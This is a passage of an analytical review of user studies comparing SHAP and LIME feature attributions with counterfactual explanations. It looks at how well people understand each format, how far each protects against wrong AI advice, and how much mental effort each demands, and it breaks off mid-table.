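Collaris and colleagues found that people make the mistakes the theory predicts when asked what raising an input would do to a predicted house price. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked Mechanical Turk participants a similar question with a known correct answer, whether the model's output would rise if a particular input increased. Participants, 20 in each group, answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The researchers also trained a computer program on 1,000 such questions, giving it the same information as each group.

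| Information added to the case and prediction | People's accuracy | Trained program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME scores | 69.4% | 99.7% |
| SHAP scores | 41.4% | 64.9% |
| No explanation | 48.6% | 60.3% |

People with SHAP scores did no better than chance. Their accuracy was slightly below 50%, so the scores may have misled some of them, though it didn't differ significantly from accuracy without an explanation. The program was almost always right with LIME but did only a little better with SHAP than with no explanation, which suggests that the SHAP scores contained little information about the answer. Better training for the participants would probably not have helped much. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP isn't designed to answer this question, and that only some of the people with LIME learned to use it well.

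The ranking reversed when the question changed. Other participants looked at scatter plots that combined the explanations of 1,000 cases and judged whether the model's training data contained a particular error, in which average values had replaced missing ones. Accuracy was 67.4% with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME. This task suits a data scientist more than a nurse, but the result shows that SHAP scores can carry information that LIME scores lack.

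A reviewer most needs to understand the model when a case is close to the threshold, where a small error in the data could reverse the decision. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) found in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* that SHAP explanations were harder to apply to such a case. Their 46 participants, who had backgrounds in data science or machine learning, studied explanations for three apartments that a model had classified as low-priced, then answered questions about how each input affected the classification of two new ones. The inputs had neutral names such as F1 because people in an early trial had relied on their existing beliefs about things like crime rates.

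Participants gained two points for a correct answer and lost one for a wrong answer. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for an apartment far from the model's decision boundary to 5.55 for one close to it. With LIME, the scores were 5.42 and 6.00, not a significant change. SHAP's clear lead over LIME disappeared near the boundary, but SHAP was not clearly worse there. Each score comes from a single apartment, so something else about the second apartment may have made it harder. The fall is still notable because participants had more practice by the second apartment. They also didn't seem to notice their difficulty. Of 20 people asked to compare the two tasks, 15 thought the first was harder, and none of those 15 had answered the second correctly.

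Jalali and colleagues later gave participants more explained examples, including counterfactuals and cases the model had misclassified. The number who correctly identified both the true price class and the model's prediction for a test case rose from 4 to 15 of the 24 people with LIME, and from 7 to 12 of the 22 with SHAP. This suggests that the formats may work better together, but participants were answering the same questions about the same apartments for a second time, and the gains may have come from seeing the model's mistakes rather than the counterfactuals. Several people with SHAP improved despite complaining about too many bars and numbers.

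In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 British adults, mostly without technical training, four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. For each kind, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them.

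A chart of feature importance doesn't show whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, and a counterfactual that changes glucose and body mass index doesn't show that these are the two most important inputs. Only 39% of participants shown counterfactuals recognized that they couldn't make this kind of unsupported inference, and significantly fewer of those shown feature importance did. When the explanation did support the statement, 68% answered correctly with feature importance and 53% with counterfactuals. Participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits.

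Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also easy to over-interpret. That seems likely, but confusion could also explain their results. People who couldn't follow the counterfactual might have chosen "impossible to infer" and got the second question right by accident. Guessing among the three answers would produce 33%, not far below 39%. The importance chart also described the whole model, unlike a SHAP chart for one patient, and the counterfactual was text instead of a graphic. The study is better evidence that people misread both formats than that they misread feature attributions more.

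### Translating between the formats

Mothilal and colleagues relate feature attributions to counterfactual explanations through necessity and sufficiency. An input is necessary to the extent that changing it alone reverses the decision, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the decision however the other inputs change. They argue that counterfactuals show which inputs are necessary, while the attribution methods SHAP and LIME lean toward showing which are sufficient.

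In one example, a model outputs yes when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both inputs are 1, so the total is 0.55. Attributions assign x₁ much more importance because of its larger weight. But lowering x₁ to 0.88 reverses the decision, and so does lowering x₂ to 0.49, so each value is necessary for the yes. Neither is sufficient, because the total falls below 0.5 if the other input drops to 0.

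In tests on real data, the inputs SHAP and LIME ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's decision. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, changing only one of the top three produced fewer than half of the counterfactuals requested, and often fewer than 30%. Changing the inputs outside the top three produced nearly all of them. The measure is somewhat harsh because a yes-or-no input has only one other value, so it can't score above one in eight when eight different counterfactuals are requested. Still, higher-ranked inputs were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the attributions gave some guidance about what would change the decision.

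The disagreement was greatest for a hospital model that used more than 200 inputs to predict whether an emergency patient would be admitted. SHAP ranked demographic facts highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and a ranking based on counterfactuals put triage measurements first. Two doctors shown different rankings could form very different ideas of the model.

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that modified versions of the two formats are equivalent under certain conditions. The result covers Shapley values and several other game-theoretic methods of dividing credit. It doesn't let a reader treat an ordinary SHAP chart as a set of counterfactuals. In tests on three datasets, the explanations differed at each step between the usual versions and the equivalent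 ones. Albini and colleagues also warn against naively using counterfactuals to work out how important each input is.

To see why, suppose the nurse's alarm instead sounds when oxygen is low and either heart rate or breathing rate is high, and all three readings are abnormal. One counterfactual makes oxygen normal, and the other makes both heart rate and breathing rate normal. Each input changes in one of the two, so counting changes makes all three equally important. Shapley values for the decision give oxygen two thirds of the credit and the others one sixth each, which better reflects that a normal oxygen reading alone would silence the alarm. But the Shapley values would be the same for an alarm that sounds when oxygen is low or when the other two readings are both high, and a normal oxygen reading would not silence that one.

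## Whether explanations help people reject wrong AI advice

Suppose the nurse's alarm is false because the patient's oxygen sensor has come loose. The attributions and counterfactuals she sees will be the same as for a patient who really is short of oxygen, because software computes both from the readings and the model. These explanations can help her reject the alarm only if they lead her to check something, such as the sensor.

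### Persuasion, suspicion and discernment

A list of reasons can look as sensible for a wrong prediction as for a right one. Someone who takes the list as a sign that the model is reliable will accept more of its advice, both right and wrong.

Chen and colleagues asked people to think aloud while making decisions with a model's help, and found that participants rejected wrong advice in three ways. Some had a strong sense of the right answer, some knew enough about the inputs to find the explanation unconvincing, and some noticed signs that the prediction was unreliable. Chen and colleagues think feature attributions lead to overreliance because they disrupt people's own sense of the answer, can clash with their beliefs about the inputs, and give them no clear way to judge whether a prediction is reliable.

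When an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong, the gap widens between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. If it only makes them more or less trusting of the AI, both rates rise or fall together.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding written explanations raised the share of cases people handled correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement therefore came from cases where the advice was right, and the paper warns against treating it as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

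Other results are mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was correct, and others in which they reduced overreliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that attributions, examples or both together improved any form of reliance compared with AI support alone. In medicine, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023) concludes that explanations in general can introduce overreliance. According to a summary by King's College London, that study tested four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, with both correct and incorrect recommendations.

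### Why a counterfactual might prompt a check

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) expected counterfactuals to make people more careful. They reasoned that an attribution gives people support for the model's answer, while a counterfactual makes them think about how the answer could have been different. They compared this to a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that keeps users from accepting advice quickly, for example by hiding it until they have made a first judgment.

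The effect of explanations probably depends on how easy the advice is to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right. In one of its experiments, participants who saw explanations that made the AI's mistakes obvious accepted none of the wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that explanations rarely do this.

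A counterfactual that mentions oxygen gives the nurse something she can check in seconds, but a judge who learns that a defendant with fewer convictions would have been rated low-risk has nothing to check if the court record is accurate. Judges may not see the point of such an explanation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues) examines how judges respond to counterfactuals for a pretrial risk score, and takes its title from one judge's reason for dismissing them.

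Contrastive explanations can also be persuasive. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared one-sided explanations with explanations of why the AI's answer was better than an alternative, such as the person's likely answer. People overrelied on the AI at similar rates with both. Earlier research had found that people who decide first are less likely to follow wrong advice, but this protection seemed to weaken when the explanation gave reasons specifically against their choice. These explanations compared answers rather than changing inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about counterfactuals. But the interval counterfactuals that Röber and colleagues tested also made people leave more decisions to the model, so counterfactuals don't always make people more skeptical.

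### Therapists and laypeople judge stroke patients

Lee and Chew tested their idea with seven therapists, who averaged about 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten university students with none. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors bringing a cup to the mouth. They scored each patient from 0 to 2 on how fully the patient made the movement and on whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk. They then saw a neural network's score with an explanation and gave a final score.

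Each participant used two versions of the system in random order, with eight cases per version. The features version used SHAP to pick the three most important measurements and showed them on a radar chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other version added written counterfactuals. One of these described how much smaller two of the shoulder and elbow measurements would have to be for the model to change its score from full to limited movement.

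The model was wrong in five of the eight cases in each version. The table shows people's F1 scores before and after they saw wrong advice. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and missed cases.

| | Therapists, features only | Therapists, counterfactuals added | Laypeople, features only | Laypeople, counterfactuals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in F1 score after wrong advice (points) | 8.6 | 2.8 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
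| Time per decision (seconds) | 49 | 70 | 63 | 80 |

Wrong advice harmed participants' decisions less when they saw counterfactuals, but they still did worse than on their own. They also took longer, averaging 75 seconds per decision compared with 57 with features only. Wrong advice made participants agree with each other more when they saw features only, which suggests it led them to the same mistakes. They agreed less when they saw counterfactuals.

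Participants rated the features-only version as more useful, less effortful and less frustrating, but they were about evenly split on which version they preferred overall. One therapist found the chart "faster to read and process" than the text, while another valued the counterfactuals as a second view. As in the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, the explanations people rated more highly did less to protect them from the system's mistakes.

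Average trust was 73.8 out of 100 with the features-only version and 45.2 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew see the lower figure as better calibrated because the model was right in only 37.5% of cases. But if the model had been right three times out of four, the same ratings would have made trust in the features-only version look almost perfectly calibrated. The counterfactuals may just have made people trust the model less, regardless of its accuracy.

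### Would the benefit survive a better model?

According to the abstract, counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That figure is actually the net gain in right decisions over all cases, 29 out of 136. Participants accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs with counterfactuals than with features only, but also 10 fewer of the 51 right ones. Because the experiment contained more wrong outputs than right ones, the benefit of rejecting wrong outputs counted for a lot in the net gain, and the harm of rejecting right ones counted for little.

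Lee and Chew did not calculate how the balance would change with a more accurate model, but we can make a rough estimate from their counts. Let g be the drop in acceptance of wrong outputs, l the drop in acceptance of right outputs, and e the model's error rate. Counterfactuals then increase the number of right decisions if

e × g > (1 − e) × l

and the two sides are equal when e = l / (g + l).

| With counterfactuals added | Therapists | Laypeople |
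|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 35 (31 points) | 28 of 50 (56 points) |
| Fewer right outputs accepted | 6 of 21 (29 points) | 4 of 30 (13 points) |
| Break-even error rate | about 48% | about 19% |

If these drops stayed the same at other error rates, counterfactuals would help therapists only with a model that was wrong about half the time. If the model was wrong 10% of the time, therapists would reject about 31 more wrong outputs and 257 more right ones per 1,000. For laypeople, the figures would be 56 and 120.

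At a 10% error rate, the therapists' trade-off would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output were more than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could be so for advice to send a patient home, but probably not for most exercise scores. In testing, the model's F1 score was 0.93 out of 1 for the movement and 0.79 for compensation, so in ordinary use it would presumably be wrong much less often than in five cases out of eight.

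The therapists' acceptance of right and wrong outputs fell by almost the same amount, which looks like general suspicion of the AI. The laypeople's acceptance of wrong outputs fell by 43 points more than their acceptance of right ones, so they seem to have become much better at telling the two apart. But it would be surprising if counterfactuals about joint angles gave novices an ability that experienced therapists didn't gain.

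The before-and-after scores cast doubt on that result. After wrong advice, the laypeople's scores fell only 4 points less with counterfactuals than with features only, which is hard to reconcile with a 56-point difference in acceptance. The counts compare only people's final decisions in the two versions, not their first judgments, so some of the difference may have existed before they saw any advice, perhaps because the wrong outputs in one set of cases were easier to spot. People could also have rejected a wrong output and replaced it with another wrong score, which would not have improved their F1 score.

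Because there were only seven therapists, a few different decisions would also have changed the break-even point a lot. If the therapists had accepted 3 fewer right outputs, rather than 6 fewer, the break-even point would have been about 31%. The estimates are therefore more useful as a warning about the experiment's high error rate than as a guide to when a hospital should use counterfactuals.

### A good model and a poor one

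A larger experiment, which gave some people attributions and others counterfactuals, produced a different pattern. De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, recruited 215 people for a game about wild mushrooms and analyzed data from 211 of them. Players decided whether to eat or avoid each of 12 mushrooms with advice from a model, and learned after each decision whether it was a good one. Everyone played once with a model that was 96% accurate in testing and once with a model deliberately made worse, which was 60% accurate. The attributions came from LIME.

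| Share of advice followed | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 93% | 75% |
| Counterfactuals | 84% | 81% |
| No explanation | 84% | 84% |

People with attributions followed the good model more than the other groups did, and the poor model less. People with counterfactuals behaved much like those without explanations.

On an eight-item trust scale, people shown feature attributions reported more trust than the other groups, and the difference was similar for the good and poor models. De Brito Duarte and colleagues therefore warn that explanations can create trust in an unreliable system. This fits what people reported, but the group shown attributions was also the least likely to follow the poor model's advice.

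These figures combine correct and wrong advice, so they don't show how often people accepted the model's mistakes. We can work out a minimum by assuming that the poor model was right 60% of the time in the game, as it was in testing. People without explanations followed 84% of its advice, so even if they accepted all the correct advice, they must have accepted at least 60% of the wrong advice. The minimum is about 53% for counterfactuals and 38% for attributions. The true rates could be higher, because people with attributions may have also rejected some correct advice.

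The researchers suggest that the attributions helped because they also showed how uncertain the model was. If so, a plain confidence figure might have worked as well. The feedback may also have helped players learn which kinds of explanation tended to accompany bad advice. A nurse, by contrast, often finds out much later, or never, whether an alarm was justified.

The stakes made little difference to behavior. De Brito Duarte and colleagues told some players that a second poisonous mushroom would end the game and gave others more leeway. Players facing the higher risk reported less trust in the poor model, but they followed its advice about as often as the others did.

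### Explanations that people barely read

An explanation can't help people spot a mistake if they don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting attributions, but became more interested in how little attention people paid to them. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the advice of a model that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw attributions as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

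Participants spent less than five seconds on this second step in 44.8% of cases. As an attention test, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it failed to follow it. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that this test was harsh. It came with the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the model agreed, so people had little reason to read on.

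Across all cases, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the model agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a problem for any explanation format, because an explanation could in principle reveal a mistake that the reviewer and the model share, but reviewers are least likely to look at the explanation when the model agrees with them.

In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants whose first choice differed from the model's switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but the more persuasive explanation formats didn't clearly help them do so. Among people without experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched 77% of the time when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among people with experience, those who saw bar charts switched more often when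 the model was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%). The researchers did not run statistical tests on these small subgroups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice. They would have done about as well by always following the model, which was right 73% of the time. None of them saw counterfactuals, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have given those explanations more attention. People took longer to decide with counterfactuals in Lee and Chew's experiment, which suggests that they might, although extra text also takes longer to read.

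Showing explanations less often may help if people stop reading the ones that appear every time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's advice. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced overreliance in those cases by 10–23%. Showing them all the time helped less, and in one setting it left high-trust users worse off than if they had seen none.

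### Trust and shifted responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for psychological reasons why attributions might lead people to follow bad advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgment and then saw a model's advice. About half of the participants also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered some of the data so that the model was right exactly half the time.

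The researchers counted harmful switches, in which a person abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice, and helpful switches, in which a person corrected a mistake by following correct advice. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the model was, and how responsible it was for the decisions.

In the statistical model, perceived transparency appears to have two opposing effects. Among people who trusted the AI's competence equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. These indirect effects outweighed the direct benefit. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations may work as a persuasive cue.

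That conclusion depends mostly on differences in how people perceived the AI, and the explanations had only a modest effect on those perceptions. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105. From this and the spread of the results, we can estimate that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars, and about 0.1 more helpful ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations did harm overall.

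The causal order is also uncertain because the questionnaire came last. People who had followed the model may have justified this to themselves by rating it as competent or responsible. It is still plausible that explanations make people who review alerts feel less responsible. A nurse who can point to a list of reasons on the screen may feel that the decision is less her own and check it less carefully. Matschak and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which might shift responsibility in the same way.

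### What a fair test needs

These experiments don't settle whether counterfactuals are better than attributions at helping people reject wrong advice. Lee and Chew's results favor counterfactuals, but those from the mushroom game favor attributions. *Are Explanations Helpful?* found no sign that counterfactuals helped people calibrate their trust. A fair test would need a realistic error rate, because people may stop checking for mistakes if they rarely see any.

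Experiments with realistic error rates need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 390 decisions about wrong advice in each group, even if every decision were independent. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, that means about 3,900 cases per group, or 130 people reviewing 30 cases each. This is probably why researchers with access to seven therapists included so many errors in their experiment.

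The test would also need separate groups with only counterfactuals, only attributions, and AI-only support. Lee and Chew kept the features in both versions because earlier research had found that therapists wanted them. One version therefore gave people more to read, and the extra text might have slowed them down and made them more careful. A group with uninformative text of the same length would help rule this out, much as random bar charts did in the experiment by Dinu and colleagues.

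Finally, researchers should report results separately for right and wrong advice, not only the average accuracy that Haag pooled. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to a fair test, but they reported a separate analysis only for the cases where the model was wrong.

Their data also show that people can depart from a model's advice for reasons unrelated to whether a particular prediction is accurate. Some participants said they distrusted algorithms on race, and in every group people lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points among people shown only the risk score and 0.59, the largest of any group, among those shown diverse counterfactuals.

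## How much mental effort each format demands

Checking advice takes effort, and reviewers can spare little. In the stroke experiment, people spent 18 more seconds per decision when counterfactuals were present. At that rate, a nurse handling 80 alarms in a shift would spend an extra 24 minutes on them.

### What the reader has to do

To read an attribution, the nurse compares the scores, and adds some of them up if she wants to know the combined effect of several readings. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 24 students think aloud during a similar task. The students saw six facts about a wine or a mushroom, each with a weight, and predicted which of two types a model would assign. Each fact's contribution to the score was its value multiplied by its weight. Some students estimated the total, while others relied on only the most influential facts. In a later experiment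 with 340 people, relying on the most influential facts worked better than rough arithmetic when the values were large.

The researchers also asked people to make the smallest change to one fact that would switch the model's answer. People had to reason backward from the answer they wanted to a fact that could produce it. They were less accurate on this task than on plain prediction, and they did worst when they changed whichever fact came to mind.

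The result is better treated as evidence of how much effort it takes to answer a what-if question from a list of weights. Participants had to find a counterfactual themselves, whereas a counterfactual explanation supplies one, so the result doesn't show that such explanations are hard to read.

With a counterfactual, the nurse instead has to picture a patient with normal oxygen, notice how that patient differs from the real one, and use the difference to judge the real alarm. This is easy when only one reading changes. If the screen shows three altered patients with several changes each, she has to compare each one with the original and then look for what the three have in common.

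### Ratings, clocks and bodily signs

Researchers usually measure cognitive load by asking people to rate it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which began in aviation and has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, people also weight the scales by how much each contributed to their workload. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that researchers often skip this step, so a "NASA-TLX score" can mean slightly different things in different studies. Some researchers ask only one question, about how easy the task was.

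Decision time and bodily signs such as eye movements don't depend on people's own reports. They can reveal effort that people fail to notice, but they don't show whether the effort was useful or unpleasant.

An experiment on counterfactuals shows how far these measures can diverge. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model used five inputs, labeled only A to E. The students could open any of ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. For one group, the software always generated the counterfactuals with the same settings. For another, it varied the settings at random. The third group had sliders to make the software more or less likely to change a given input, or to exclude that input altogether.

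| Average per group | Fixed settings | Random settings | User-controlled settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The students with sliders reported the most mental demand and frustration, yet they spent the least time on each case. Judged by time alone, the sliders would have seemed to make the task easier. This is partly because everyone had the same half hour, so students who opened more cases had less time for each. But the random group also spent much longer on each case than the fixed group without reporting more frustration.

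The extra effort had no visible benefit. The three groups did about equally well on the test of understanding, although the students with fixed settings felt they understood the model best. Every group could request as many counterfactuals as it wanted, so these differences probably come from operating the controls rather than from having more to read. The experiment had no attribution group, so it can't show which format is less demanding.

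Ratings of an explanation's understandability also differ from measures of mental load, because they describe the explanation rather than the whole task. A person may ignore a baffling explanation and decide easily, or understand one perfectly and realize that the case is harder than it looked.

### Eight loan decisions

Federico Cau and Lucio Davide Spano compared the two formats in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. Their 288 participants decided whether to approve loans, and most had little experience with this. One group worked alone. A second saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its 83% accuracy in testing. Four more groups saw all this plus one type of explanation each: similar past applications, SHAP scores, a rule or counterfactuals.

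The SHAP chart had a bar for each fact about the application. The counterfactual group saw a table of three altered applications with the changed values highlighted. Everyone practiced on eight loans with feedback and then decided on eight more without it, earning a small bonus for each correct decision. The model was right on five of those eight. After each loan, participants rated the task from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

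Cau and Spano predicted that people with SHAP scores would be the most accurate. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.01. Neither format met that standard.

| Format | Estimated gain in accuracy (log-odds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 0.34 | 0.035 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.39 | 0.015 |

A gain of 0.39 in log-odds would raise a 50% chance of deciding correctly to about 60%, and a gain of 0.34 to about 58%. These gains appear to be relative to people who worked alone, so the estimates would include the benefit of seeing the prediction. The researchers found no significant differences when they compared the groups in pairs.

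They then looked separately at loans where the model was right and loans where it was wrong. This exploratory analysis produced the result for which the study is best known, that counterfactuals lower cognitive load and improve decisions. The estimates need careful reading:

| Estimate for counterfactuals | Value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, main term | +0.87 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy, interaction with correct AI | −0.84 | 0.013 |
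| Reliance, interaction with correct AI | +0.98 | 0.005 |
| Cognitive load, interaction with correct AI | −0.48 | 0.0009 |

In a model like this, the main term gives the effect for one kind of loan, called the reference level, and we add the interaction to get the effect for the other kind. Cau and Spano don't state the reference level, but we can work it out. Agreeing with the AI leads to a correct decision when the AI is right and a mistake when it is wrong.

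If the reference level is "AI wrong", counterfactuals raised accuracy by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, and so lowered agreement with it by the same amount. When the AI was right, they raised both accuracy and agreement by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03. The effect on agreement was then 0.90 higher for right advice than for wrong advice, close to the reported +0.98. If the reference level were "AI right", the reliance interaction should have been about −0.90. The standard errors also fit the first reading, because they imply a more precise estimate for right advice, and the experiment had five loans with right advice and only three with wrong advice.

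The gain in accuracy appears to come almost entirely from loans where the AI was wrong. For someone with a 20% chance of overruling a mistake, counterfactuals would raise that chance to about 37%. The researchers instead write that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions but may have lowered accuracy on them. Both can't be true, because relying on a correct prediction is the same as being accurate on it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, later describe the gain as occurring when the AI was correct, which the estimates don't support either.

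Better resistance to wrong advice would be more valuable to a reviewer than the benefit described. But the evidence for it comes from three loans and an unplanned analysis, one of several the researchers ran. Another set of loans could easily give a different result.

The load estimate is harder to interpret because Cau and Spano don't report the main term. The effect of counterfactuals on difficulty ratings was 0.48 points lower when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Counterfactuals could have lowered the ratings by 0.48 points when the AI was right and left them unchanged when it was wrong. They could equally have left the ratings unchanged when the AI was right and raised them by 0.48 points when it was wrong.

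The second possibility fits the accuracy results fairly well. If counterfactuals made people doubt bad advice, deciding whether to follow that advice should have felt harder. In that case, the study would have found that counterfactuals increased mental effort where it was useful, rather than reduced it.

Participants also found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP scores. Those who saw counterfactuals even found the model's prediction and confidence harder to understand than the group that saw no explanations did, although both groups saw this information presented the same way. People who saw similar past applications had a nearly identical table but showed none of the effects on accuracy, reliance or load, so the table layout probably doesn't explain those effects.

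Low effort did not indicate a good decision. The model confidently recommended approving one loan that should have been refused, and only 14.6% of participants got it right. Participants on average rated its difficulty at 3.3, lower than most of the other loans. High model confidence lowered difficulty ratings by about 0.4 points overall, whether or not that confidence was justified.

### X-rays, credit risks and security alerts

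*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) tested five kinds of explanation with 271 prospective physicians, using X-ray images from a COVID-19 task. The five included "why" explanations, which point to the inputs that mattered, and "how-to" explanations, which are counterfactuals. The kind of explanation strongly affected mental effort, performance and time.

Herm combined these three outcomes into a measure of mental efficiency, which is high when people perform well with little effort and time. Explanations of individual predictions ranked above more general ones. Attributions and counterfactuals both belong to the higher-ranked group, so the ranking is better evidence for explaining individual predictions than for choosing one format over the other.

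Attributions might still take less effort than counterfactuals when the data are images. Software can highlight a suspicious area on the X-ray the doctor is already looking at, while a counterfactual requires her to compare that X-ray with an altered one. With a table of vital signs, a counterfactual can be as short as "normal oxygen, no alarm", so an advantage on X-rays wouldn't necessarily carry over to the nurse's screen.

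The opposite preference appeared when both formats were short sentences. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, a study from Bielefeld University, had 280 people rate explanations of a model that predicted credit risk. Each person saw one of three types:

- Plain explanations named the most important inputs ("Because X, the prediction is P").
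- Counterfactuals described a change that would alter the prediction.
- Complex counterfactuals combined two changes that together would leave the prediction the same, beginning with "even if".

About 75% of participants found the counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70% for each of the other two types. The difference across the three types was statistically significant, but that test doesn't show that counterfactuals were more understandable than plain explanations. The percentages are approximate and aren't fully consistent across different groupings of the same answers.

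Plain explanations became more understandable as the number of inputs rose from one to three, but counterfactuals stayed about the same and complex counterfactuals became less understandable. A single reason may not have seemed enough to explain a credit decision, while a second hypothetical change was one more thing to keep in mind. Liedeker and colleagues did not measure effort, though, and the plain explanations had no scores for readers to compare or add.

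In a security task, workload was highest with counterfactuals, and accuracy was fairly high. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats and two kinds of harmless event. Each person handled four alerts with each of four displays. The counterfactual display had a panel that opened to show what would have lowered the alert's priority, sometimes with sliders for trying out other values.

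| Display | Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | Seconds per alert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 37.5 | 18.4 | 65% |
| Written reasons | 42.1 | 16.7 | 71% |
| Counterfactuals | 58.3 | 21.2 | 78% |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 49.6 | 19.1 | 82% |

The counterfactuals seem to have prompted useful checking, since people were significantly more accurate with them than with a confidence bar or written reasons alone. But people were at least as accurate with the combined display, and it took less effort. The 7-point gap between counterfactuals and written reasons comes to about seven alerts out of the 96 decisions made with each display. None of the displays used attributions, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends caution because of the small sample.

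### Why the findings conflict

Some of these experiments added a second explanation to the first, while others replaced one with another. The stroke study added counterfactuals to a feature chart, but Cau and Spano gave each group only one kind of explanation. The longer decision time in the stroke study is therefore compatible with the lower difficulty rating in Cau and Spano's experiment.

The explanations also varied in length. One study in the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues measured an explanation's complexity by counting its separate variables, or "cognitive chunks". By that count, a counterfactual that changes one reading is much simpler than a SHAP chart with 11 bars. But three altered cases can be more demanding than the chart because the reader has to keep track of which changes belong together. Having to follow several changes may also have lowered the clinicians' ratings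 of counterfactuals.

Charts and text also differ in the effort they demand, since a reader can find the longest bar at a glance but has to read a sentence through. The Bielefeld study used only sentences, and the apparent advantage of attributions disappeared. But the medium doesn't always matter. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used one of three explanation formats for an optimization task, and workload ratings were almost the same across formats. Adding an explanation lowered mental demand and effort in that experiment, but not the overall workload score.

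Expertise could increase or reduce the effort a counterfactual demands. An experienced nurse knows what a normal oxygen reading looks like and can easily picture the altered patient, but she may also think of more things to check. A novice may struggle with the altered case, or accept it quickly without seeing what is odd about it. *Show Me How* (2025) found no significant difference in workload between novices and better-informed users of a chatbot that explained counterfactuals, but both groups were non-experts and neither used attributions.

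Few of the comparisons hold the amount of information equal:

| Experiment | What it compared | Was the information equal? |
|---|---|---|
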